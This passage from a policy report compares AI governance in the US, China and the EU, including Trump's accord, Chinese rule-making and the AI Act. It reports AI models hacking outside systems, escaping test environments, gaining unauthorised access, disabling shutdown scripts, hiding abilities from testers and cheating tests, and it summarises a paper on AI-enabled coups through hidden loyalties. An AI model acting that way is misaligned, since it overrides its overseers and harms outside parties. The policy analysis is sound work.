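| Receive reports from all of the above and make sure that fixes happen | An independent committee of the company's board |

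Under the accord, no government body checks the companies. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies can still decide what their oversight covers (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). For example, an auditor might examine only the controls that a company has chosen to adopt.

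The board committee may still be an improvement. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee that hears directly from the safety team and the auditors could catch that kind of failure if its members are willing to overrule the chief executive. State law may also give some of the promises more force. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety plan, so a company that copies the accord into its plan would make its moral obligation legally binding.

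Trump deserves some credit for getting six rivals to sign the accord. Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Amodei signed too but told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord allows for that reading, since it mentions that laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

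Trump also signed an executive order that day telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). He asked Congress to put the new name into law. The change may cause confusion, because researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, and a federal document about "SI" may now concern an ordinary chatbot. The renaming gave AI companies no new safety duties.

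### Is discretion better than a rule?

The best argument for discretion is speed. The Commerce Department could restrict two models without waiting for Congress, which had passed no law on frontier AI. Waiting could be dangerous if a company were about to release a model that could shut down hospitals. But a statute could allow the same speed by granting an emergency power. The Center for American Progress itself suggests that Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

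There is also a good case for keeping the test questions secret, as even Tillipman accepts, because a developer could train a model to pass a published test. But attackers would gain little from knowing how long a review takes, which official decides or how a company can appeal. The need to keep test questions secret is therefore a weak reason to withhold the whole framework.

It is harder to judge how presidential discretion affects accountability. Voters can blame a president more easily than a regulator they have never heard of, and AI was an issue in the November midterms. But voters cannot assess decisions they don't know about. The Constitution also bars Trump from being elected again, so voters can now punish only his party.

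Critics worry most about favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration giving early access to the Republican National Committee but not its Democratic counterpart, or delaying one company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. It gives no evidence that either has happened. The evidence from actual cases is mixed. Anthropic, whose chief executive had clashed with the administration, was subjected to both the supply chain label and the export controls. But OpenAI, which was on better terms with the White House, also had to delay its model, which suggests that officials were reacting at least partly to what the models could do. Still, OpenAI received only a request, while Anthropic received a legal order. Without a public explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether this difference was due to the models or to the companies' relationships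 with the administration.

Unpredictability does harm even when each decision is sensible. Anthropic's models were offline for 19 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days between its limited launch and the reported approval. Companies can plan around delays of that length if they know about them in advance. Planning is much harder when an order could come at any time, particularly for a bank or hospital that has built its systems on one model.

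Discretion may also discourage people from reporting bad news. If a developer cannot predict the standard it will be held to and expects to lose a product for admitting a dangerous ability, it has a reason not to look too closely for one. Developers have continued to disclose incidents so far, perhaps partly because of California's reporting law. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents of their own. Officials, too, may hesitate to bring warnings to a president who has called such concerns a conspiracy. This is difficult to measure because there is no record of warnings people decide not to give.

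Finally, courts need a government action they can review. When a company challenges an ordinary regulation, judges examine the agency's reasons and evidence and can strike the rule down as arbitrary. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of this review, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. A request like the one to OpenAI leaves even less to challenge, because the company agreed. Anthropic's early success in California against the supply chain label was possible partly because Hegseth had acted formally and publicly. An administration that wants to avoid judicial review could therefore make more requests and issue fewer orders.

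The case for discretion is therefore strongest in the first days of an emergency. By December 2026 the June scheme was six months old, and the reasons for running it without published procedures were much weaker.

### What Congress could do instead

The proposals before Congress and the public differ mainly over whether the government can stop a model and what it has to prove first.

OpenAI wants a federal system that builds on existing voluntary testing. Its proposal, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, argues that the federal government has resources no company can replicate, such as classified intelligence and expertise in defending against biological and nuclear weapons. But the evaluator in this plan could not block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out. Anthropic's June framework would have given the government that power. Senator Bernie Sanders would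 go much further by forcing a pause and making the most advanced AI illegal. Other members of Congress have introduced a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress calls early attempts to address the problem.

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws.

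Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. It also looks weaker than what Anthropic had publicly requested. In June the company proposed letting the government block a model that failed its tests, and in September Heck asked for power to block models that "prove to be unsafe". An imminent catastrophe is much harder to prove than a failed test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for instance, did real damage, but a government lawyer would have struggled to show beforehand that they were about to cause a catastrophe. Another problem is that anyone can act as an evaluator, so a developer could choose an undemanding one. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

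The draft does have one clear advantage over the system Trump has built. Officials would have to bring evidence to a judge, so a president could not remove a product because he disliked the company. The draft makes the government prove danger, whereas an aviation-style system makes the developer pass a test first. If a few weeks' delay would do little harm and one bad release could do irreversible harm, the developer should have to prove its product is safe. The case for a judge is stronger if officials are likely to abuse their power or test badly. A law could also combine the two approaches by letting officials impose a short pause on their own authority and requiring them to go to court to extend it.

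Any of these laws would need people who can do the testing. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that no public or private institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale. It proposes giving the work to organisations with a record of serving the public interest. For example, the research institute RAND could contribute its experience with classified work, and the Center for Democracy & Technology its knowledge of civil rights. That would make testing less dependent on the president and the companies, though somebody would still have to pay the evaluators and secure their access to the models.

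### Could control of AI itself become the danger?

So far the question has been whether a president would use power over AI well enough to keep others safe. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a leader with privileged control of very capable AI could instead use it to seize power.

The paper's argument starts from the fact that nobody can take over a country alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, and coups often fail because too many of them refuse to cooperate. AI that could do their work would remove that obstacle. The paper describes three ways this might happen. A head of state could have military and government AI systems openly built to obey him personally. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into a system, and that loyalty might pass to later systems if AI helps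 to build them. Or a small group could get exclusive access to AI abilities such as planning, weapons design and hacking when nobody else has anything comparable.

"AI-Enabled Coups" covers company executives as well as presidents. It recommends that developers and governments agree on rules against AI helping with coups, that independent auditors check AI systems for hidden loyalties, and that several independent bodies share access to the most powerful systems so that no leader controls them alone.

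This gives wider significance to the Pentagon dispute and to Trump's June memorandum against suppliers that limit how the government uses their products. A supplier that refuses to support mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons is a small obstacle to the kind of takeover the paper describes. Trump's voluntary testing scheme is a less convincing example, because seeing a model up to 30 days early does not give the government control of it, and the company normally then sells it to everyone else.

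One reply is that the alternative may be worse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that leaving superintelligence to the heads of private companies would be dangerous. An American president works within a constitution, a military chain of command and the courts, while a chief executive faces much weaker checks. This is a good argument against trusting companies, but it works only while the checks on the president hold, and the coup argument is about how AI could weaken them.

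Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the view of AI that such fears depend on. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that institutions take decades to adopt a powerful technology, however quickly researchers improve it. If so, armies and ministries will not hand over their work to machines all at once, and legislatures and courts will have time to respond. Models have improved very quickly since then, but that does not settle the matter, because their claim is about adoption. The Iran war counts somewhat against them, since the US military had already adopted AI for targeting. But people still gave the orders and flew most of the missions, and they could have refused.

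The proposed remedy has its own risk, because every additional body with access to a model like Mythos is another place from which a spy or criminal could steal it. Sharing access with Congress's own experts, a court-appointed evaluator or an inspector general would add only a handful of people, and would be much safer than a general release. The larger difficulty is political, because a president would have to agree to let people independent of him examine systems he controls.

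## How does Xi Jinping's leadership shape China's AI rules?

Xi Jinping has sometimes intervened personally in how China regulates business. He cancelled the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group after Jack Ma, the founder of its affiliate Alibaba, criticised the government, and he gave ministries feedback on their plans to crack down on private tutoring. But *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) found no sign that Xi had managed AI rules in this way. State media did not credit him with directing them, and many of the provisions came from academics and think tanks. Xi has said more about AI since 2023, but he still mostly sets a direction and leaves the details to others.

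### From a signal to a rule

Sheehan describes a "policy funnel" that starts with a change in the world. Xi's priorities and party doctrine determine what kind of problem officials think the change is. Scholars, companies and journalists then argue about remedies, and ministries write the rule. In practice, a proposal often goes back and forth between these stages.

The rule on deepfakes took about five years. Face-swap videos caught the Chinese public's attention, and between 2017 and 2020 regulators took stopgap measures while asking analysts and technical bodies to study the options, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). In October 2018 the Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so officials, held its first study session on AI. At these sessions an expert lectures, Xi speaks, and the state news agency publishes a summary from which officials across the country can learn his priorities.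 In a speech that year, Xi said China must ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable. The Chinese word for "safe" also means "secure", so an official could take this as an instruction to prevent accidents, stop hackers or censor chatbots.

In December 2020 the party's Central Committee published a plan, the first party document to call for measures on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), whose main job is controlling online content, published a draft rule on deepfakes in January 2022 and issued the final version that November with the industry and public security ministries. Signing a rule makes other ministries more likely to help enforce it, though they also compete with the CAC for influence.

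People outside the government also influenced the rules. The technology company Tencent popularised the term "deep synthesis", which sounded less alarming than "deepfakes", and the CAC adopted it. Journalists and academics documented the dangerous schedules that algorithms set for food delivery workers, and their work led to protections for those workers in the 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms.

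### What companies got changed in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the CAC finished the deepfake rule. The CAC decided it needed another rule and published a draft on generative AI in April 2023. Some of the draft's demands were close to impossible to meet. For example, it required developers to ensure that their training data was true, which nobody can do for text from millions of websites.

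Scholars held round tables and published articles proposing specific changes to the draft. The search company Baidu, which had released a limited version of its chatbot a month before the draft came out, lobbied more quietly. The final measures, published in July, adopted many of the scholars' suggestions, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
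|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Research and development | Covered | Exempt if nothing is offered to the public in mainland China |
| Banned output | Retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | Remove it, correct the model and report it, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
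| Politics | Must reflect "core socialist values" | Must uphold "core socialist values" |

The companies and scholars therefore won concessions on technical feasibility but none on politics. The research exemption matters most for frontier AI, because a laboratory can train and use a very capable model internally without being subject to the measures. A Chinese company whose agents escaped during testing, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, could have argued that the measures did not yet apply.

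Xi may have had little to do with the softening. Economic growth had fallen to 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, signed the final measures second, after the CAC and ahead of five other agencies. Signing order is a rough guide to an agency's power in Chinese government, so this suggests that officials responsible for growth had gained influence. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese AI law scholar, titled an analysis of the changes "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", a common party phrase.

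### What Xi has said about risk

The Politburo held its second study session on AI on 25 April 2025. The official summary, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), quotes Xi as saying that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as opportunities. He asked for faster work on laws and ethical standards, and for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. This takes up one paragraph of a summary that is mostly about chips, software, data, industry and talent.

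In November 2025 the Politburo held a study session on controlling the internet. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes in *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) that Xi seems to see AI as more of a help than a threat to the party's control of online discussion.

Xi was more explicit about loss of control on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he asked the world four questions, starting with how to get along with thinking machines. He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". In the same passage he objected to countries "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, presumably referring to American chip controls.

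Officials soon repeated these phrases. On 14 September, TC260, a technical committee that writes cybersecurity standards under the CAC's guidance, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). In the preface, TC260 promises to seek answers to Xi's four questions, and one of the framework's principles repeats his sentence about human control almost word for word.

The idea that humans should keep control of AI is older than Xi's speech. An expert committee connected to the science ministry put it in writing in 2021. The first version of TC260's framework, in September 2024, already included a scenario in which AI obtains resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Experts probably persuaded the leadership at least as much as they followed Xi's instructions.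 His endorsement still matters because officials who raise the subject can now quote the general secretary.

### Self-reliance and rapid adoption

Xi wants China to build its own AI chips and basic software so that foreign governments cannot cut it off. When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, Beijing delayed the purchases while officials debated whether buying the chips would deepen China's dependence on the United States. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that China's top AI companies wanted the H200 because Chinese chips could not replace it for some work. This push for self-reliance may therefore have slowed Chinese frontier AI in the short term, though nobody adopted it for safety reasons.

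Xi also wants AI used across the economy, under the slogan "AI Plus". In mid-2025 the Carnegie Endowment called it a rallying cry without a plan of action. That August the State Council published a plan with targets, including an adoption rate above 70% for AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Provinces had already set their own goals. Liaoning, for example, wants an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

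One contributor to DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI* thinks this emphasis explains why Beijing has tried to widen access to data and computing power instead of backing a few chosen companies to build human-level AI. If so, Xi is less focused on a race to superintelligence than many in Washington assume. But quickly deploying agents in hospitals, factories and government offices creates more places where they can do damage. TC260 tries to satisfy both of Xi's demands with a framework that calls innovation the "first priority" and preventing risk the starting point and goal of governance.

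### What the rules cover

China's binding AI rules are mostly about content, and its documents on loss of control are mostly guidance.

| Measure | Binding? | Political content | Loss of control or catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Yes | A central concern | No specific test |
| Content labels, September 2025 | Yes | Help officials identify and trace AI-made material | No |
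| Amended Cybersecurity Law, January 2026 | Yes | Covers banned online content generally | A general call for AI risk monitoring and assessment |
| Guidelines on agents, May 2026 | Guidance | Not the main subject | Finding, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour |
| Safety framework 3.0, September 2026 | No | Covers illegal and false output | Covers both |

Under the 2023 measures, a company must complete a security assessment and file details with the CAC before it launches a chatbot that could influence public opinion. The CAC registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment reports that CAC inspectors concentrate on whether models give acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions. A 2024 technical standard requires companies to keep a bank of questions that their model should decline to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95%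 of them in a test.

These controls can still affect a model's answers when it is used abroad. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank critical of Beijing, reports that some foreign firms using a DeepSeek model tried to remove its pro-party bias and sometimes failed.

The labelling rules require visible notices on AI-generated material and hidden tags in the file. They were a main reason for stricter enforcement in 2026, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). Labels help against fraud and fake news, whoever the victim is, but they do not stop an AI agent from hacking a power station.

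The amended Cybersecurity Law is the only one of the five measures that the national legislature passed. Under its new article on AI, the state is to support research, data and computing power, and to improve ethical rules and safety supervision. The article does not define which models are too dangerous to release.

In The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment contrasts China's AI rules with California's. California requires safety plans that cover loss of control and mass deaths, while China's rules focus on information control and data protection. Chinese companies face more rules before a launch than American ones do, but California's law is stricter on catastrophic risk.

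The 2026 framework covers frontier risks in the most detail. TC260 warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and may advance faster than people can predict or control. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers and broke into outside systems to get better test scores. The last example closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face. TC260 also promises research into shared rules for catastrophic risks. It acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which most leading Chinese laboratories publish.

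Companies don't have to follow the framework. In an interview carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a yardstick that regulators can use to assess companies. That gives it some force, since Chinese companies have good reason to avoid annoying the CAC, but an engineer who wants to delay a launch can't cite it as a legal duty.

More rules are on the way. In July the authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models, covering problems such as data leaks and false answers, according to Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026). In November a research institute under the industry ministry, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and others signed a voluntary pact on agents, described in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). Its eight commitments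 include both better security and faster deployment in industry. The state planning body says it is preparing safety standards for every stage from development to deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports that gives no timetable. These plans could be delayed. The State Council announced work on a comprehensive AI law in June 2023, and the government later put it off.

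### The export controls proposed in October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The proposal would ban the export of core technology for large models trained on the country's most sensitive data, and for agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would also control the export of some designs for advanced AI chips.

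China's proposed export controls would cover running restricted models on computers overseas but not access over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already released as open source would be exempt. Washington's June action against Anthropic restricted who could use the company's models, whereas China's draft would protect secrets and know-how. The controls would do little to prevent misuse, because a foreign criminal could still use a Chinese model online or download one already published.

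The commerce ministry calls the revision of its export control list routine and says it is not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The ministry does revise the list from time to time, but even a routine list can be useful in a dispute with Washington. In 2020 the ministry added recommendation algorithms, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of the video app TikTok.

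### Why regulation swings between lax and harsh

In *High Wire* (2024), Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains the swings between lax and strict enforcement. China's leaders cannot follow every industry, so they send broad signals and rely on agencies to act. Agency officials answer to their superiors, and courts and voters rarely restrain them. When the leader seems to want growth, strict enforcement can hurt an official's career, so problems build up. When the leader seems angry, officials compete to look tough. They are also slow to report the damage they cause, so the leadership may learn of it only when investors flee or unemployment rises, and it then sends the opposite signal.

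Between 2020 and 2022, Chinese regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, opened an investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in New York, and wiped out most of the private tutoring industry. Officials then spent much of 2023 trying to reassure businesses.

The Carnegie Endowment argues instead that the party tightens control when it feels technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosens it when it feels weak. The crackdown came when Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition, and the loosening followed ChatGPT. This account better explains when the party changes course, while Zhang's better explains why agencies overshoot. The two are compatible, but neither clearly predicts what happens after early 2025, when DeepSeek's success restored Beijing's confidence in its technology while the economy stayed weak.

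The generative AI measures are weak evidence against Zhang's theory. The CAC's draft was too strict, but scholars and companies got it changed within three months, without a crisis. The treatment of DeepSeek fits the theory better. Provincial officials reportedly screened its investors and told headhunters not to approach its staff, and some employees handed in their passports. The officials may have been guessing that Beijing would want a newly prized company protected.

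In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang argues that the recent rules are more lenient than they look and mainly signal support for the industry. She worries that dangers could grow unnoticed until they cause an accident or even a disaster. Her theory of the swings suggests that a crackdown would follow. An agency that fears blame might also hide early warnings from the leadership, a serious weakness in a system that depends on one man's attention.

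### Is the concern about safety real?

Some Americans who have discussed loss of control with Chinese experts think the concern is real. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a six-day visit in April 2026, when they met officials, researchers and people from industry. They concluded that the two countries had a basis for structured talks. They went to make the case for such talks, so they are not neutral observers, and their hosts had reasons to be agreeable.

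Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser on China, has called Beijing's concern performative. The gap between guidance and binding law supports this view, as does the way Beijing talks about foreign companies. On 13 September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. When Anthropic called for a slowdown that month, the state newspaper Global Times dismissed it as a Cold War tactic. TC260 also publishes a full English translation of its framework, so it is writing partly for foreigners.

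But much of the evidence was meant for Chinese readers. The summary of a Politburo session sets priorities for party officials, and the May 2026 guidelines cover how Chinese developers should handle agents that misbehave. The party also has a selfish reason to worry. The government checks how chatbots answer questions about Taiwan, so it is unlikely to be relaxed about AI that nobody can control.

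Beijing can sincerely fear American AI without becoming more cautious. Lee notes that it first treated Mythos as hype, then grew concerned that American firms might build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. That concern gives Beijing a reason to want rules on misuse and a way to communicate in a crisis, but also a reason to build an equivalent to Mythos as fast as possible.

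Chinese laboratories' publications give some support to each side. Around the time of DeepSeek's breakthrough, 16 companies announced safety commitments similar to those that international firms had made in Seoul in May 2024. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. The laboratory also tested whether models could help with biological weapons or hacking, deceive people, or copy themselves, and reported that none had crossed its red lines. Western laboratories test for the same dangers, and the results were not needed for censorship.

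The leading commercial laboratories have published less. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 but did not publish a detailed safety evaluation until that September, when a version of its paper appeared in the journal *Nature*. The company acknowledged that jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat safeguards, made the model much more likely to give harmful answers. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, gave DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) an F for safety. No company scored above a C+, and the grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, which disadvantages firms with different disclosure norms. Good intentions may also not be enough to make a model safe. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a closed test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, much as American models have done elsewhere.

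The "performative" label therefore fits Chinese researchers badly. It more plausibly describes the government, which has written detailed warnings about loss of control but has so far turned few of them into binding requirements. A laboratory's silence is hard to interpret, because the Carnegie Endowment expects companies to become more reluctant to depart from the party's unspoken preferences as Beijing pays them more attention. Beijing would show its priorities more clearly if it held back a valuable Chinese model because the model might escape control or help somebody make a weapon. The CAC can keep a chatbot off the market, but the 2023 measures give it no specific test for either danger.

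## Who leads in the European Union, and what did they do to the AI Act?

Nobody in the EU can change AI policy with just a signature, the way Trump can. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, has the most influence over what the Commission proposes and how firmly it enforces the law. President Emmanuel Macron of France and Friedrich Merz, Germany's chancellor since May 2025, lead the two most populous member states, but they need support from other governments and a majority in Parliament. Together these leaders secured a delay to the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses and special treatment for machinery. The duties on frontier models stayed in the law, although France, Germany and Italy had tried to keep them out in 2023.

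### What the makers of frontier models must do

Most of the AI Act concerns what people use AI for. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict rules for "high-risk" uses, including sorting job applications and marking exams, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. A separate chapter requires makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

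The makers of the most advanced models have further duties because the Act treats these models as posing "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and in California's law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. It may argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the duties apply unless the Commission agrees. The threshold is under review, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

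The company must test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks from its development, sale and use. It must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and misuse. Publishing the model's weights does not exempt a company from these duties. However, companies do not need the Commission's consent to release a model, so the Act is not a licensing system.

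These duties are broad, so a code of practice, written by independent experts and published by the Commission in July 2025, fills in the details. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral have signed the whole code, while Musk's xAI has signed only the safety chapter, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta refused to sign. The code is voluntary, but companies that stay out must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

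The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

### What France, Germany and Italy wanted in 2023

The Commission's original proposal in April 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models. After ChatGPT's release, Parliament voted in June 2023 for binding duties on "foundation models", the usual term at the time. By October 2023, negotiators for Parliament and the member states were close to agreeing on heavier duties for the most powerful ones.

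In November the governments of Macron, Olaf Scholz and Giorgia Meloni objected and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in a joint paper. Developers would publish a description of each model's abilities and limits, and would face no penalties at first. The three governments argued that the risk lies in how people use AI, so the law should regulate uses rather than the underlying technology. That makes sense for software that sorts job applications, which does no harm until an employer relies on it, but less sense for the agents that attacked Hugging Face before any customer had used them.

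France and Germany also had AI companies to protect. Mistral, founded in Paris that spring, hoped to compete with OpenAI, and its advisers included Cédric O, Macron's former digital minister. Germany's Aleph Alpha had just announced more than $500 million in funding from backers including SAP and Bosch. Italy had no comparable company, but its government was working with the other two on a common industrial policy for AI.

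Most EU laws need the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments in the Council, representing at least 65% of the population. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half the population between them, which gave them a strong position, but it takes at least four governments to block a law. They might have found a fourth, but they accepted a compromise in December after three days of talks.

The compromise kept the codes, but as a way to comply with binding duties that the Commission can enforce with fines. It also gave lighter duties to open-weight models below the systemic-risk tier, which suited Mistral. Days later, Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced. Ambassadors from all 27 governments still endorsed the text in February 2024, and Parliament passed it in March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

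### The turn to competitiveness

The political mood changed soon after the Act became law. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on competitiveness that von der Leyen had requested. Draghi counted about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and argued that this regulatory approach held back innovation. That November the EU's heads of government called for a "simplification revolution". By mid-2026 the Commission had proposed ten packages of amendments to existing laws, on subjects from farming to defence, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

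Von der Leyen's second Commission took office in December 2024, with Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish conservative, in charge of technology. Two months later it announced that it would withdraw the AI liability directive, a 2022 proposal. The directive would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. Both provisions would have helped victims, who cannot easily find out why an AI system did what it did.

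The Commission's reason was that it saw no prospect of agreement on the text. Victims still have some recourse under a revised product liability directive, which makes producers liable for defective software. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. The directive covers injury and damage to property but not, for example, discrimination by a recruitment tool.

### Pressure from Washington

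The Commission announced the directive's withdrawal on 11 February 2025. On the same day, at a summit Macron hosted in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Virkkunen denied that American pressure was the reason. The timing is weak evidence against her, since several governments had never liked the directive.

The pressure then increased. When the Commission confirmed the code of practice that August, the US administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Later that month Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies. In November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told EU ministers that they could have a better deal on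 steel and aluminium if they reconsidered their digital rules. In December, after the Commission fined Musk's social network X €120 million under a law on online content, the US barred Thierry Breton, von der Leyen's former technology commissioner, from entering the country.

### The Digital Omnibus

European companies wanted changes too. By July 2025, 40 large businesses had signed a petition called "Stop the Clock", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one, only for the rules on high-risk systems.

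National governments had also asked for a delay. Sweden and Czechia had wanted one for months, according to CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*. On 18 November 2025, at a summit in Berlin, the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said that uncertainty about the Act was slowing innovation while the United States and China led. Her German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, preferred to build products first and check their safety afterwards, according to *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (Armangau and Genovese, 2025). The next day the Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The AI part then went ahead separately so that it could become law before the high-risk rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

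Merz wanted exemptions as well as a delay. In April 2026 he told an industrial fair in Hanover that the rules were a "straightjacket" and that he would try to exempt industrial AI where possible, according to Reuters' *Germany’s Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation* (2026). The European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group in Parliament, made a similar demand. heise online's *Blockade in Brussels* reported that this was a sticking point in the negotiations, and talks broke down on 28 April after 12 hours. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May that gave Merz part of what he wanted. It took machinery out of the Act's direct scope and left the Commission to write AI safety requirements under the existing law on machines. For medical devices, lifts and toys, the Commission may set aside parts of the Act, but only where other laws already impose similar requirements.

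The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the main changes:

| Part of the Act | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as recruitment, exams, credit and policing | Delayed 16 months, to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products | Delayed 12 months, to 2 August 2028 |
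| Training staff to understand AI | Softened from ensuring that staff know enough to supporting their learning |
| Watermarks on AI-made material | Systems already on sale got until 2 December 2026 |
| Banned practices | Extended to AI that makes child sexual abuse material or fake sexual images of real people |
| Duties on general-purpose models | Unchanged |
| The AI Office's powers | Widened to cover some products that model makers build on their own models, and AI in very large online platforms |

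The amendments rolled back the duty to train staff, which had applied since February 2025. The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* is otherwise correct in saying that they rolled back nothing already in force.

The delay matters less for the risks of frontier AI than the headlines suggested. The postponed rules cover uses such as recruitment, where biased software can ruin someone's career but will not help anyone make a pathogen. The main exception is AI that controls critical infrastructure, where the rules might have limited the damage from a failure or an attack.

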